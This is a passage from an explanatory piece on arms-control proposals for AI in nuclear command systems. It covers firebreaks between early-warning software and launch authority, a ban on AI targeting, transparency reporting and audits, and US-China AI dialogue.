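Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, thinks the principle of keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not enough. In his July 2026 speech, he proposed that nuclear-armed states build "firebreaks" into their command systems to automatically block any step towards nuclear use that a person hadn't approved. For example, programs that assist with early warning would stay physically disconnected from launch authority. He also wants states to stop using AI to select nuclear targets before or during a war.

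A physical gap would work much like a coded lock. It would stop a software fault from launching missiles, but it wouldn't raise $v$ because it wouldn't give anyone a new opportunity to cancel retaliation. It could lower $r$ slightly if carrying information across the gap by hand took time. It wouldn't make officers better at recognizing false alarms, because they would still be reading the program's conclusions. The ban on AI targeting would help with a different problem, in which a program offers a president three strike plans but doesn't include the option to wait.

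Kimball also wants states to move away from prompt retaliation, which would give people more time to check a warning. How much this would weaken deterrence depends on how many weapons and commanders would survive an attack during the wait. He is willing to accept a weaker deterrent because he rejects reliance on nuclear deterrence altogether, but a government that relies on it could adopt only the firebreaks.

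His other proposals deal with trust. States would report regularly to a group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command and what they have done to reduce the risks. A report could state whether warning software has any connection to launch systems, or whether officers can see the original sensor readings, without revealing where anything is. In Kimball (2026), *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, a September editorial, he also proposes independent audits but doesn't specify who would conduct them. A state's own auditors could see everything, but an enemy might not believe them. The enemy would trust foreign auditors more, but the state probably wouldn't let them see much.

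The editorial urged Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to begin talks on AI in nuclear weapons systems at their September summit in Washington. Axios reported afterwards, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), that the two countries would hold a dialogue on advanced AI, and the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. If faulty software produced a false warning of attack, such a channel might help by letting one government quickly ask the other what had happened. Neither measure is in itself a promise about who can launch nuclear weapons or a way to verify the promise Biden and Xi made in 2024.
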